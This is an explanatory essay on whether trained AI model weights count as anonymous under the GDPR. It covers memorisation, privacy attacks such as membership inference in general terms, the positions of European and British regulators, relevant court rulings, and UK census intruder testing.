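# Whether trained model weights should count as anonymous with respect to their training data

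## Trained weights, training data and why anonymity matters

A machine learning model is a mathematical function whose output depends on many numbers, called weights or parameters. A training procedure adjusts these numbers repeatedly until the function reproduces patterns in a collection of examples, the training data. The examples often describe people, such as patients, customers or anyone with a page on the web. A developer who wants to publish the trained weights therefore has to know whether they still contain information about those people, or whether training has reduced the examples to something as impersonal as a table of averages.

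The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers personal data but not anonymous information, so whether it applies to trained weights depends on whether they count as anonymous. Information is anonymous, roughly, if nobody could identify a person from it by means that someone is reasonably likely to use. Statistical agencies make a similar decision before they publish a census table or a survey file, using tests and numerical thresholds. It is unsettled whether those tests and thresholds can be applied to model weights.

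### From averages to stored records

Suppose a hospital trains a neural network, the type of model behind most current AI, to predict how a patient's history will continue. The procedure starts from random weights. It runs a batch of patient records through the function and measures the error of the predictions, a quantity called the loss. For each weight it then calculates whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss, and moves the weight a small step in the direction that lowers it:

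new weight = old weight − step size × (change in loss per unit change in the weight)

After many thousands of training steps, every record has slightly changed many weights, and no weight reflects only one patient's record. In *Ensuring and facilitating the exercise of data subjects’ rights* (2026), the French data protection authority, CNIL, describes each record's contribution as diffuse and notes that researchers are still looking for ways to trace it.

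In a small model this is harmless. To fit a straight line that predicts blood pressure from age, software needs only five totals: the number of patients, the sum of their ages, the sum of their blood pressures, the sum of the squared ages, and the sum of age times blood pressure. The line has two weights, a slope and an intercept, and with 5,000 patients neither changes much if one patient is removed. Brännvall, Forsgren and colleagues (2026) accordingly class the coefficients of a linear regression as aggregate statistics in *Model Weights, Airlocks and Sandboxes*. But if the same method is used on only two patients, there are as many weights as records. The line then runs exactly through both points, and anybody who knows the two ages can read off both blood pressures.

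Large models have billions of weights, and researchers have measured how much information those weights can store. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained language models on random data, which has no patterns to generalise from, so anything the models learned about it had to be memorised. Storage levelled off at about 3.6 bits per weight in GPT-family models. The figure depends on the set-up. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports about 0.78 bits for another family of models trained on random labels, while *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) summarises earlier estimates as 2 to 4. At eight bits a character, a 2,000-character patient summary takes up 16,000 bits, so a model with one billion weights could hold the equivalent of nearly 49,000 such summaries at 0.78 bits per weight, or 225,000 at 3.6.

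A model may have the capacity to memorise patient records without doing so. Morris and colleagues found that models memorise until their capacity is full, then memorise particular examples less and generalise more. A model whose training data far exceeds its capacity can therefore retain little of the average record. The risk is much greater when a hospital takes a large existing model and trains it further on a few thousand case notes. The average can also mislead, because models tend to memorise rare and duplicated records first, as CNIL warns in *Analysing the status of an AI model with regard to the GDPR* (2026). A patient with an unusual disease may therefore be exposed when the typical patient is not.

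Regulators have disagreed about whether trained models contain personal data. The Hamburg and Danish data protection authorities have held that large language models contain none, because training turns text into abstract probability weights; the Danish authority likened models to statistical reports. Nolte, Finck and Meding (2025), in *Machine Learners Should Acknowledge the Legal Implications of Large Language Models*, reply that encoding has never mattered in data protection (a JPEG is also unreadable until software opens it) and that nobody can query a statistical report with a person's name. *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which promotes consistent application of the GDPR across Europe, is closer to their view. It accepts that personal data may remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters and asks authorities to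 decide case by case. The comparison with a statistical report is fair for the blood-pressure line, but for a model with room for tens of thousands of records, it assumes what the developer would have to show, which is that the model contains no personal data.

### What an attacker might recover

Memorisation is when a model retains details of particular training records, as opposed to general patterns. For example, one patient in the hospital's training data is a man with Fabry disease, a rare inherited disorder, who came in with kidney failure on 3 March. If the hospital's model gives 3 March a far higher probability than any other date for his admission, it has memorised his record, because medical knowledge alone would not supply the date.

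Attacks on models differ in what the attacker learns. Membership inference means judging from a model's behaviour or weights whether a particular record was in its training data. For example, an insurer that already holds the man's history could feed it to the model, find the loss suspiciously low and conclude that he was a patient at this hospital. If the hospital had trained only on people with Fabry disease, the same conclusion would reveal his diagnosis. Extraction recovers the content of training records, as when someone types the opening of the man's discharge letter and the model continues with the rest, including the date. Reconstruction calculates a record, or an approximation of it, as when an attacker searches for the laboratory values that would best explain the weights and finds values close to the man's own. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, lists data reconstruction and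 membership inference as separate attacks. Usage elsewhere is looser, and the EDPB speaks of extraction even where someone deduces personal data from the weights with hardly any querying.

Two rates describe how well a membership attack works. The true positive rate is the share of training records that the attack correctly flags, and the false positive rate is the share of other records that it wrongly flags. If an attack flags 50 of 1,000 patients whose records were in the training data, and 1 of 1,000 patients whose records were not, the rates are 5 per cent and 0.1 per cent. Both rates are needed to judge an attack, since one that flags everybody has a true positive rate of 100 per cent. The attack in the example misses most of the patients in the training data, but 50 of the 51 patients it flags were in it.

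When a model is trained on electronic health records, it is hard to tell whether it is recalling a patient's data or applying general medical patterns. If it continues a diabetic's history with a prescription for metformin, it may have stored that patient's prescription, or it may only reflect what doctors give most diabetics. To separate the two, *Constructing and Validating Memorisation Audits for EHR Foundation Models* (2026) proposes varying how much of a patient's history the tester supplies and adding clinically independent controls. It also cautions that aggregate scores can hide leakage about a small number of patients.

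Removing names from records before training does not settle whether the trained weights are anonymous. *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* (Tonekaboni, Fallahpour and colleagues, 2025) presents memorisation tests designed for models trained on health records that had already lost their identifiers. A hospital that replaces names with code numbers and keeps the key has pseudonymised its records. The GDPR still treats these as personal data, because someone with the key or enough outside knowledge can restore the identities. In a small town, for example, a man with Fabry disease who went into hospital on 3 March is easy to identify even without his name. Records are anonymous only if no one can restore the identities by any reasonably likely means. Nolte and colleagues suggest that personal data inside a model are also a form of pseudonymised data, since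 they are unreadable at sight but can be attributed to a person with an extra step.

### Publishing the file or answering queries

The hospital could share its model by handing over the weights, or it could keep them and run a service that answers users' queries. With a service, the provider decides who can send queries, how often, and how much each answer contains. It can also watch for suspicious use and tighten the controls when someone publishes a new attack. Anyone who has the weights can run any number of queries unobserved, inspect the model's internals and alter it. The EDPB similarly distinguishes between an internal model that only employees can access and a public one, open to an unknown number of people with an unknown range of methods, and allows for different levels of testing.

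How much access to the weights helps an attacker depends on the attack. Brännvall and colleagues point out that the best-established membership inference attacks use only a model's outputs, and under an idealised account of training, an attacker who can see the loss on a record gains nothing from also seeing the weights. But researchers have reconstructed a significant part of the training data from the parameters of some trained classifiers. Testing only for membership inference therefore misses part of the risk of publishing the weights.

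Attackers can succeed against a service even when its answers contain only a label such as "high risk", though they need more queries, and a cap on queries per account does little against someone with many accounts. Brännvall and colleagues cite a report by the AI company Anthropic of campaigns that used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges. Those attackers wanted to imitate the model rather than recover its training data, but using many accounts would get around a cap for either purpose. Still, the file and the service can differ enough to be treated differently in law. CNIL accepts that a model may be personal data while the use of a system built around it falls outside the GDPR, provided that tests show the safeguards are robust and that no user can access the model itself.

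A provider can shut down a service, although users keep the answers they have already received, but it cannot recall weights that others have downloaded. Grasshoff, Hansen and colleagues report in *Models in the dark* (2026) that Meta's Llama models have passed one billion downloads, and they consider it nearly impossible to inform everyone who has downloaded such a model. Recipients also train models further, merge them with others and publish the results. CNIL's *Open source AI project* describes how personal data in one model is likely to pass to models derived from it, and then to models derived from those. CNIL has built a tool, Genmod, that traces these connections using public data from Hugging Face, the main platform for sharing models (*AI: the CNIL updates its traceability tool*, 2026). Genmod helps to find published models related to a given model, but not copies on private disks.

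Publishing a corrected version doesn't repair the damage either. Suppose the hospital removes the man's influence from its model and publishes new weights. Anyone who kept the old file now has the versions from before and after the deletion, and Grasshoff and colleagues report studies in which attackers used such a pair to recover the deleted data. The developer must therefore apply any protection before releasing the model.

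### What the label decides

If the weights are personal data, almost anything a person does with them needs a legal basis, such as consent or a legitimate interest. According to Nolte and colleagues, this covers uploading, downloading, storing, sharing and further training, so a university group that downloads a model from Hugging Face may have obligations alongside the company that made it. CNIL likewise says that distributors and deployers (organisations that use a model) must inform people, let them exercise their rights and keep the model secure. The EDPB adds that a deployer should look into how the developer trained the model, for instance whether the data came from a breach or whether a court or authority has already found an infringement. Fines for the most serious violations can reach 20 million euros or, for a company, 4 per cent of worldwide annual turnover if that is higher. An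 authority can also order the erasure of a model.

If the man with Fabry disease is entitled to have his data erased from the model, what the hospital must do depends on how it has shared the weights. If it offers the model as a query service, it has one copy to correct. If it has given the weights to a few partners, it must make proportionate efforts to tell them and, in CNIL's view, supply an updated version. If it has published the weights, it must take reasonable steps to inform others who control copies. CNIL regards retraining without the person's records as the most effective remedy, and output filters as a fallback where retraining would be disproportionate. Filters are of little use for published weights, because a recipient can run the model without them.

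Even when everyone agrees that a model is personal data, these rights may give the people whose data it contains very little in practice. In its guidance, CNIL allows a provider to refuse a request that would impose a disproportionate burden, for example when a public figure asks to be removed from a large language model that would be very expensive to retrain. CNIL also accepts that providers generally cannot find everything a model has retained about a given person, and a provider that demonstrates this may be able to refuse the request. Grasshoff and colleagues call that a dangerous loophole if authorities interpret it broadly.

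If the weights are anonymous, nobody who holds the file has data protection duties for it. The EDPB considers that illegal training on personal data should not affect a model's later operation if the finished model is demonstrably anonymous, though authorities can still act against the training itself. Developers therefore have a strong reason to claim anonymity. But if someone extracts personal data from a supposedly anonymous model, the provider may have a data breach, which it must report to the authority within 72 hours if people are at risk, and CNIL may require it to retrain or withdraw the model. CNIL would not necessarily blame a provider that had tested the model properly and could not have foreseen the advance in attacks, though this would not help the people whose data was extracted.

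### Two questions

Arguments about weights often confuse the question of whether anyone can recover information about a person from the file with the question of what evidence would show that nobody can. A successful extraction settles the first question, but a failed one leaves both open, because the attack may have been too weak and nobody can inspect billions of weights directly. According to Brännvall and colleagues, testers can instead measure whether the model's behaviour depends on a person's data strongly enough for an attacker to notice.

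Under the EDPB's opinion, an authority that cannot confirm from the documentation that a developer took effective measures to anonymise its model may treat that as a breach of the duty to demonstrate compliance, even if the weights contain no personal data. But there is no agreed way to supply this evidence. CNIL began *PANAME*, a project to build a privacy-auditing tool for models, after observing that no unified framework for such tests existed. The EDPB's draft guidelines on anonymisation, adopted in July 2026, call for testing but don't specify how to design a test or how far to rely on its result.

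## What data protection law asks of a model

Article 4 of the GDPR defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person, but no article defines anonymous data. Courts and authorities rely instead on Recital 26, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the articles. Under the recital, a person is identifiable if the controller (the organisation that decides why and how to process the data) or anyone else could identify them by means reasonably likely to be used, given the cost, the time and the technology available. Data can therefore be anonymous even if the likelihood of identification is not zero. If a well-equipped laboratory would need years to recover the Fabry patient's admission date from the hospital's weights, the weights could still be anonymous, because European courts disregard means that require disproportionate effort.

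### Two conditions for anonymity

In September 2024 the Irish data protection authority asked the EDPB whether a model trained on personal data always falls outside the definition of personal data. The EDPB answered in a December 2024 opinion that this depends on the model. Some models cannot count as anonymous because of what they are designed to do, such as a speech model further trained on one person's recordings to imitate their voice, or any model built to answer questions about particular people from its training data.

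Other models have to meet two conditions for every person in the training data. The likelihood that someone extracts the person's data directly from the model must be insignificant, and so must the likelihood that someone obtains it by querying the model, on purpose or by accident. Extraction can be probabilistic, so an attacker who works out from the weights that the man was very probably admitted on 3 March may have extracted personal data.

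The EDPB requires both conditions because a safeguard such as an output filter can satisfy the second without helping to meet the first. It therefore wants every assessment of a model's anonymity to consider direct access to the model, which everyone has once the hospital publishes the weights.

A 2014 opinion by the EDPB's predecessor gave a shortcut for deciding whether data are anonymous. Data qualify if nobody can possibly use them to single out a person, link data about them or infer anything about them, and data that fail this test need a thorough evaluation of the risks. The EDPB expects that models will very likely need the thorough evaluation, so in practice most developers will have to argue about likelihoods. Nolte and colleagues therefore overstate the requirement when they read the EDPB's own opinion as demanding that models pass the impossibility test, which they call a very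 high bar.

### The evidence a developer must keep

The EDPB's December 2024 list of attacks to test against includes membership inference, reconstruction and exfiltration of data from the model. It also includes attribute inference (working out an unknown fact about someone from known ones), regurgitation (output that directly relates to training data) and model inversion (working back from a model's outputs to features of its training data). The EDPB did not mean the list to be complete, so a model that withstands these attacks may still be vulnerable to others.

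Test results are only part of the file that an authority would want to see. According to the EDPB, it should ideally contain:

- any data protection impact assessment, or the reasons for not doing one, and the advice of the data protection officer;
- the measures taken to reduce the likelihood of identification, for each source of training data, with the assumptions about attackers behind them;
- the theoretical case that the model resists attack, including the ratio of training data to parameters;
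- reports of who tested the model, when, how and to what extent, with the results;
- what the developer told deployers and the people concerned about the remaining risk.

A model with one billion weights has room for between 49,000 and 225,000 patient summaries, so 5,000 of them would fill between 2 and 10 per cent of its capacity. The hospital therefore could not use the ratio to argue that the model lacked room to memorise them. The EDPB treats none of these items as conclusive, whether present or absent, so a developer could supply all of them and still fail to persuade an authority.

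### Anonymous for whom?

Whether data are anonymous can depend on who holds them. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency that deals with failing banks, collected comments from former shareholders and creditors of the Spanish bank Banco Popular. It replaced the commenters' names with codes and passed the comments to the consultancy Deloitte, which did not have the key. In *EDPS v SRB*, decided in September 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union accepted that such data can be personal for the organisation that holds the key but not for every recipient. The court still held that the SRB should have told the commenters about Deloitte, because that duty arose when the SRB collected the comments, and the SRB could identify the commenters at that time.

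The ruling underlies much of the EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), a draft that was open for public comment until 30 October 2026. Under the draft, an assessor first works out for whom the data are supposed to be anonymous, then considers what each of those parties could do to identify people. If the hospital gives its weights to a research institute for the institute's own purposes, the institute's means of identification matter. The hospital's means matter if it gives the weights to a contractor that only runs the model on its behalf, because otherwise a controller could escape the GDPR by outsourcing.

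The EDPB leaves little room for a university group to argue that weights are anonymous in its hands because it lacks the skill to attack them. A holder that could easily hire someone to identify the people in the data has the means to identify them. And if a holder is reasonably likely to pass the data on, and one cannot rule out that the recipient could identify the people, the data become personal for the holder as well. This matters a great deal for published weights, which people routinely copy, modify and republish. The argument is stronger for an institute that keeps the file secure and does not share it.

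Publication also changes who the likely attackers are. In one of the EDPB's examples, a research institute keeps a table of diagnoses under strong security. Anyone who knew that a patient was in the table, and knew the patient's sex, year of birth and rough postcode, might be able to infer the diagnosis. Friends and relatives may well know all this, but the institute can disregard them because a leaked table is extremely unlikely to reach them. The hospital could not make the same argument about weights on a public website, because the man's neighbours, colleagues and insurer could all download them. It also could not rely much on a licence that forbids extraction, because the EDPB does not count a contractual ban as a legal prohibition and accepts it only as a supplement to technical measures.

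The EDPB calls the analysis of each party's capabilities the contextual approach. It also offers a simplified approach, which takes less work because the assessor ignores differences between parties and treats a means available to one as available to all. The contextual approach follows the legal standard more exactly, but the assessor may overlook somebody's means and wrongly declare the data anonymous. With the simplified approach, the more likely mistake is to treat anonymous data as personal. The simplified approach doesn't make the law stricter, so finding a weakness with it doesn't prove that the data are personal. For published weights, the two approaches should give similar answers, because the assessor has to consider almost anyone's means in either case.

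The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that the European Commission proposed in November 2025, would narrow the definition of personal data. Information would not be personal for an entity that cannot itself identify the person, and would not become so merely because a later recipient could. The provision about later recipients would contradict the EDPB's rule about passing data on. A company that could not extract anything from a model might then publish the weights without treating them as personal data, even if it expected more capable people to download them. In February 2026 the EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, urged legislators not to adopt the new definition, and the draft guidelines of July 2026 use the existing one.

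### Why inference is the test that matters for weights

After establishing whose means of identifying people count, the assessor applies three criteria. No Record Isolation means that the data contain no unique combination of attributes relating to a single person. No Linkage means, roughly, that nobody can match a record to information about the same person elsewhere. No Inference means that nobody can draw a specific and meaningful conclusion about a person from the data. Data that satisfy all three are anonymous. Data that fail one are not automatically personal, but the assessor must look further.

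Weights have no rows to isolate or match, so whether a model counts as anonymous will usually depend on whether someone can infer personal data from it. The EDPB describes models as data aggregated into correlations, from which an attacker can learn something new about a person by prompting with what they already know. Someone who knows that the man has Fabry disease and went into hospital with kidney failure could put those facts in a prompt and see what date the model generates.

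An inference is "specific" if it concerns a single identified or identifiable person. To be "meaningful", it must also be liable to affect that person's rights and interests, rely on the data under assessment, and not be obtainable from general knowledge or from data about the population at large. Suppose a bank learns from old loan records that people with certain attributes tend to default, and applies this to a new customer. The bank has inferred personal data about the customer, but this does not make the records personal, because the customer was never in them.

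The distinction is harder to draw when the person *was* in the training data. The EDPB would ideally have the assessor trace how the inference came about, but in a neural network this is rarely possible. It therefore allows a with-and-without comparison, which a footnote sets out in symbols. Let D be the original data and D′ a copy from which someone has removed all data relating to one person. Let A be the process that turns the data into the thing under assessment, which for a model is training. The assessor produces A(D) and A(D′) and tries to infer the same property, S, of the same person from each:

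- if the inference works equally well from A(D) and A(D′), it does not depend on the person's data;
- if it works only from A(D), it does, and the model contains information relating to that person.

Suppose the hospital's model gives a 62 per cent probability that the man was admitted on 3 March, while a model trained without his data gives 0.3 per cent, about the same as picking a day of the year at random. The hospital's model learned the date from his data. But if the hospital's model and one trained without a diabetic patient's record both give a 71 per cent probability that she takes metformin, the prediction does not depend on her record, even if it is correct.

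This is the most useful idea in the guidelines for the problem of weights, because it replaces an argument about what weights are with something people can measure. It is also harder to carry out than it looks in symbols. D′ must contain no data relating to the man, and his sister's notes may mention his diagnosis and admission, so removing his own record may not be enough. Training usually involves random choices, so two models can differ even when trained on identical data. To tell his influence from chance, the hospital would need to train several models with his data and several without it. Checking all 5,000 patients would require training many thousands of models, which might be feasible for a small hospital model but not for a large language model.

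The EDPB also does not specify how large the difference must be. It refers to a significantly different belief that could affect someone's actions. A rise from 0.3 to 62 per cent clearly qualifies. A rise from 0.3 to 0.9 per cent triples the probability but would probably not change anyone's conduct, although an attacker might combine it with other evidence. When the original data no longer exist, the comparison is impossible, and the assessor may instead show that the inference could have come from general knowledge or from information about the population.

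In membership inference, an attacker makes the same comparison with a single model, trying to tell whether it is A(D) or A(D′). The EDPB treats this as a distinct form of inference that may also help an attacker carry out others.

### One exposed patient is enough

The EDPB requires the likelihood of identification to be insignificant for every individual, though not equally low for all, and it regards an attack as successful even if it works on only one person. A hospital's dataset is therefore not anonymous if the hospital can show that only 4,999 of its 5,000 patients are safe from identification. A dataset that mixes anonymous and personal records counts as personal unless its holder treats the parts separately. The owner of a spreadsheet can comply by moving the risky rows to another file, but this is impossible with model weights because one patient's influence isn't confined to a part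 of the file that the hospital could remove.

The rule makes averages nearly worthless as evidence of anonymity, and a tester has to look for the worst-protected people.

A correct inference does not always count as a successful attack. In Example 20 of the guidelines, someone uses a dataset about a large organisation to infer its employees' salaries. One inference is right, but the person can only guess which. The EDPB concludes that the technique does not violate No Inference, because it cannot identify anyone with sufficiently high confidence.

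Suppose an attacker asks the hospital's model for the admission date of each of the 5,000 patients. If the model gives every answer a probability of about 2 per cent and one happens to be right, the attacker has learned nothing usable. But if it gives one answer a probability of 95 per cent and the rest 2 per cent, the attacker knows which to believe. A tester who holds the records can see correct answers in both cases and might report a leak in both. The test should therefore count only the answers that an attacker could identify as trustworthy, using signals an attacker would have.

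### Do weights hold personal data at all?

The fullest argument that language models store no personal data is in *Large Language Models and Personal Data*, a discussion paper that the Hamburg data protection authority (HmbBfDI) published in 2024, before the EDPB's opinion. It starts from the fact that language models divide text into tokens, which are usually shorter than a word. A typical model splits the name Mia Müller into "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller". During training it learns, among much else, that "Mü" is more likely to be followed by "ller" than by "he", which would make "Mühe", the German word for effort. The name itself is not stored anywhere. An IP address or a vehicle identification number is personal data because it stands for a particular person or thing, which "ller" does not. HmbBfDI concludes that weights do not "relate" to a person in the legal sense, so the means available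 to an attacker are irrelevant.

This argument would apply equally to an ordinary text file, where no single letter relates to Mia Müller but the order of the letters makes the file personal data. Weights can preserve order too, as they do in a model that produces the rest of the man's discharge letter when given its opening. HmbBfDI adds that training, unlike encryption, leaves no key that would restore all the original data. But a JPEG also discards part of the original image, and people remain recognisable in it. A single identifiable person is enough to make a dataset personal, so weights can be personal data even if nobody can recover all the training data from them.

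The Danish authority's 2023 comparison of a model to a statistical report has a similar weakness, because some statistical reports contain personal data. In an example from the guidelines, a company publishes the total pay of its engineers, €550,000, while an internal report shows that there are six engineers and that the five in one team earn €480,000 together. Anyone with both documents can work out that the sixth earns €70,000. Aggregation makes such deductions harder, but whether it prevents them depends on the figures.

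HmbBfDI's second argument is stronger because it concerns likelihood. It concedes that attackers have made fine-tuned language models reproduce training data, but argues that these attacks may require disproportionate effort or break the law. It reasons that the average user lacks the expertise, that developers block known attacks, and that an attacker needs the original training data to tell a real record from an invented one.

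Recital 26 covers any other person, however, so the average user is the wrong standard. In *OC v Commission*, the Court of Justice judged a press release from the viewpoint of investigative journalists, whose research skills exceed most people's. Developers cannot block new attacks on weights that others have already downloaded. The EDPB now considers most documented identification techniques increasingly accessible, even on ordinary hardware, and expects AI agents to make them cheaper still. The Board accepts the general assumption that people obey the law, but evidence can rebut it, for instance if nobody enforces a ban or people have broken it before in comparable situations. A ban would be difficult to enforce for weights on a public website, because an attacker can work unobserved and in any country.

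HmbBfDI's best argument is about verification, and Example 20 lends it some support. An attacker who cannot tell whether the model memorized a detail or made it up may not have identified anybody. But there are ways to check without the training data. The attacker might already know part of the man's history, find the rest in a local newspaper, or notice that the model is far more confident about this date than about others. HmbBfDI is also right that output can match training data by coincidence, which is a reason to make the with-and-without comparison rather than assume its result.

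Michael Veale, Reuben Binns and Lilian Edwards had reached nearly the opposite conclusion in 2018, arguing that model inversion and membership inference could make some models personal data, much as pseudonymised records are. Nolte and colleagues built on their work, citing estimates that language models can memorise between 0.1 and 10 per cent of their training data verbatim. They claim only that some language models are personal data, which is much easier to defend than a claim about all of them or none. Their example, in which the model GPT-J completes a sentence about the last name of the US president with "Trump", is less convincing. They chose a famous man to avoid exposing a private person, and say that the argument works for anybody.

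Under the draft guidelines, a model that can name a president might not contain personal data, because an inference is not meaningful if it could come from general knowledge. If this exception covers only generalisations, such as that green is a popular colour, a model that has memorised facts about celebrities contains personal data. If it also covers well-known facts about individuals, many of the facts that a language model can recite fall outside No Inference, although the GDPR protects personal data that are already public. This problem does not arise for the hospital's model, since hardly anyone knows when the man was admitted.

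### Britain and California

British data protection law derives from the GDPR, and the UK regulator, the ICO, also puts the burden of proof on developers. According to Osborne Clarke's *Artificial intelligence*, a law firm's commentary, the ICO's position in December 2024 was that developers may not treat their models as anonymous unless they can demonstrate that individuals cannot be identified. Developers should also design their systems so that they can find a given person's data at every stage, including inside the model, which is hard to do with a neural network. The ICO's *Engineering individual rights into generative AI models* records that, during the consultation, developers called retraining a model to erase someone's influence impractical or technically infeasible, and preferred output filters. Civil society groups replied that developers who cannot uphold people's rights are acting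 unlawfully.

In October 2026 the regulator, now the Information Commission, published expectations for developers of generative AI. According to Jameson's *Mind the gap*, they cover five topics, including models and personal data. Jameson finds British and EU guidance broadly aligned, with differences in practical detail, required documentation and the treatment of especially sensitive data such as health records. Stan's *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents* (2026) reports that ten large developers, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, made or promised changes to how they handle personal data. But the regulator also said that current training practices make it hard for developers to comply with the law, and it has raised the problem with the government.

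California's AB 1008, in force since January 2025, settled the question of storage by providing that personal information can exist in abstract digital formats, including AI systems capable of outputting personal information. A Californian developer therefore cannot argue, as HmbBfDI did, that numbers by their nature cannot be personal information. The criterion is what a system can output, which fits a chatbot better than a file of weights alone, and the statute does not specify how likely the output must be. California also excludes much publicly available information from its definition of personal information, so a model that repeats facts from public records may cause fewer legal problems there than in Europe.

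### When to attack a model, and how hard

The French regulator, the CNIL, has the most practical guidance on applying the European standard. It tells providers to analyse whether each model trained on personal data is anonymous, starting with indicators of risk. These include names, exact birth dates, duplicates and rare cases in the training data. They also include having many parameters relative to the data, signs of overfitting (fitting the training examples too closely), and a purpose that involves generating content similar to the training data. Successful attacks on comparable models count as well. One indicator may be enough to require attack tests, but a model with none of them may still have memorised training data.

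In an example from CNIL, researchers train a network on the energy consumption of several households to recognise their domestic appliances. Only a few of these households own a particular appliance. The network may be noticeably more confident about them than about households outside the training data that own the same appliance, and an attacker could use the difference to find out which homes took part. CNIL considers attack tests necessary because the data include rare cases and the network has many parameters, even though the data include no diagnoses and the model generates no text.

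CNIL recommends starting with easy attacks and moving on to harder ones. In another of its examples, a hospital takes a language model trained on public text and trains it further on pseudonymised medical reports. Simple queries extract personal data from the public text but nothing from the reports, so the hospital knows that the model is not anonymous. It can stop testing and assume that the medical data are just as easy to extract, or try stronger attacks to find out how exposed the patients are, which affects the safeguards it will need.

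If the easy attacks on a hospital's model all fail, the hospital must still test every attack that someone is reasonably likely to use before it can call the model anonymous. CNIL warns that resistance to one technique does not imply resistance to another. It also wants the documentation to cover a range of attackers, from the weakest to the strongest, and the provider to check regularly whether the analysis still holds.

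## Tests by human intruders

Before publishing a table, a statistical agency can ask a few people to try to identify someone in it. This check, called the motivated-intruder test, became established in Britain after a dispute about abortion statistics. In 2005 the ProLife Alliance, an anti-abortion group, asked the Department of Health for figures on abortions for certain fetal abnormalities. The department withheld counts from one to nine because it feared that readers could learn something about individual women. The High Court ruled in 2011 that the detailed figures were not personal data. A key reason, according to *Intruder Testing on the 2011 UK Census* (Tudor, Cornish and Spicer, 2013), was that the department had no practical evidence that anyone might re-identify the women. The Information Commissioner's Office cited the case when it recommended the test in 2012.

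### What the intruder knows and can do

In 2012 the ICO described an intruder who starts with no prior knowledge but takes all reasonable steps to identify people in the data. The intruder is reasonably competent and can investigate, but has no specialist hacking skills or equipment.

The current guidance, ICO's *How do we ensure anonymisation is effective?*, is broader, though ICO is reviewing it after a change in the law in June 2025. The intruder can use the internet, libraries and public records, question people who know the person, and even advertise for them to come forward. ICO now lists AI chatbots among the obvious sources. It also asks organisations to consider what the intruder already knows, since an estranged partner or a stalker knows far more than a stranger and may be sure the person is in the data. For high-value data such as confidential files, organisations should also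 consider intruders who have specialist equipment or would commit crimes. Patient records are confidential, so the hospital should consider these intruders as well as a competent amateur.

An organisation can run the test itself, hire outsiders such as ethical hackers, or do both. Like the EDPB, the ICO does not count a lucky guess as identification. For methods, the ICO refers to the Anonymisation Decision-Making Framework, which covers penetration tests, the computer security term for authorised attempts to break in. The Government Analysis Function, which supports analysts in the British civil service, notes that officials often use intruder tests to check figures requested under freedom of information law.

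### The 2011 census exercise

For the 2011 Census, the Office for National Statistics (ONS) planned tables for areas with as few as 40 households and 100 people. Some cells count a single person. To protect people who stood out, the ONS swapped some households with similar ones in other areas before compiling the tables, and did not disclose which. A reader who finds one widowed man in his thirties in a table cannot know whether he lives in the area or the ONS moved him there. The ONS therefore required "sufficient uncertainty" rather than the failure of every attempt at identification. Tudor and colleagues take "sufficient uncertainty" to mean at least that most claims to have identified someone are wrong.

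Anyone who saw the unpublished tables needed security clearance, so the ONS recruited its 18 intruders from its own staff and contractors. They ranged from administrative officers to directors, and only two had significant experience of disclosure control. Each picked an area to examine, and many enjoyed looking for their own household or their neighbours.

Each session began with a 20-minute briefing and lasted about three and a half hours. The intruder had one laptop with census tables, from a set of 89 chosen because they were likely to be the riskiest, and another with unrestricted internet access. The ONS also supplied maps, a guide to finding people online, and up to £50 to spend on websites that charge for personal details. Intruders could look for themselves, people they knew or strangers, and could start from the tables or from public information.

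For every claim, the intruder wrote down a name, an address, the cell in the table and a level of confidence. To check it, ONS staff found the record behind that cell in the processed database and used its form number to call up a scan of the original census form. The claim was correct if it matched the name and address on the form.

The 18 intruders made more than 50 claims. Two made none and nobody made more than eight. The published breakdowns imply that about 45 per cent of the claims were correct, but the intruders were poor judges of which ones:

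| How confident the intruder was | How many claims were right |
|---|---|
| Under 20 per cent | None |
| 20 to 39 per cent | 11 per cent |
| 40 to 59 per cent | 38 per cent |
| 60 to 79 per cent | 67 per cent |
| 80 per cent or more | 47 per cent |

Intruders were wrong in more than half of the claims they were most certain about. The dip in the last row may be due to chance, because each group was small. Intruders were right in 61 per cent of their claims about themselves or their family and 36 per cent of those about neighbours. Some failed to find even themselves, in certain cases because they had forgotten what they wrote on the form. All but one of the claims were about people the intruder knew personally. Only one attempt to link public information to a table produced a claim, and that claim was wrong. Hardly any intruders learned anything new about the person they had found, although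 some may not have tried to.

The ONS concluded that its protection was sufficient, and the ICO endorsed the work. The intruders relied heavily on tables that included age and sex, and their results helped the ONS prioritise tables for review before it settled the final designs. An earlier test led to a bigger change. Students who examined reoffending data for the Ministry of Justice matched a profile to an offender named on a local news website, and the data were aggregated further before release.

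The ONS used friendly intruders again for the 2021 Census. Most failed, according to its *Disclosure Control for Census 2021* (2023), but they confirmed that detailed categories were risky in tables for small areas. For that census the ONS swapped between 7 and 10 per cent of households, partly to stop readers from recognising people spontaneously, and added small random changes to some counts.

The 2011 result seems to fall short of the EDPB's standard, which requires the likelihood of identification to be insignificant for every person, because the intruders' claims about neighbours were right 36 per cent of the time. The ONS could argue that someone who spots a neighbour in a table of age and marital status learns almost nothing, but anyone who recognised the man with Fabry disease in the hospital's data would learn that he had been a patient there. The ONS had also deliberately made the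 intruders uncertain by swapping records, a step that ordinary training doesn't include.

Tudor and colleagues caution that ONS employees may differ from real intruders in background and motivation, and that the sessions were short. The eighteen sessions of three and a half hours total 63 hours, much less than strangers could spend on a file that stays online for years.

### Language models as intruders

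A competent amateur can read a census table but can do very little with a file of weights. Recovering training data from weights has usually required someone who can run the model, choose an attack and interpret small differences in probability. An intruder of the kind the ICO described in 2012 would probably give up, and the hospital would learn only that amateurs fail. But plenty of people who download models are experts, and the ICO considers researchers who want to demonstrate a weakness to be likely intruders. Amateurs can now get help from AI agents, which are language models that use tools such as web search to carry out a task in several steps.

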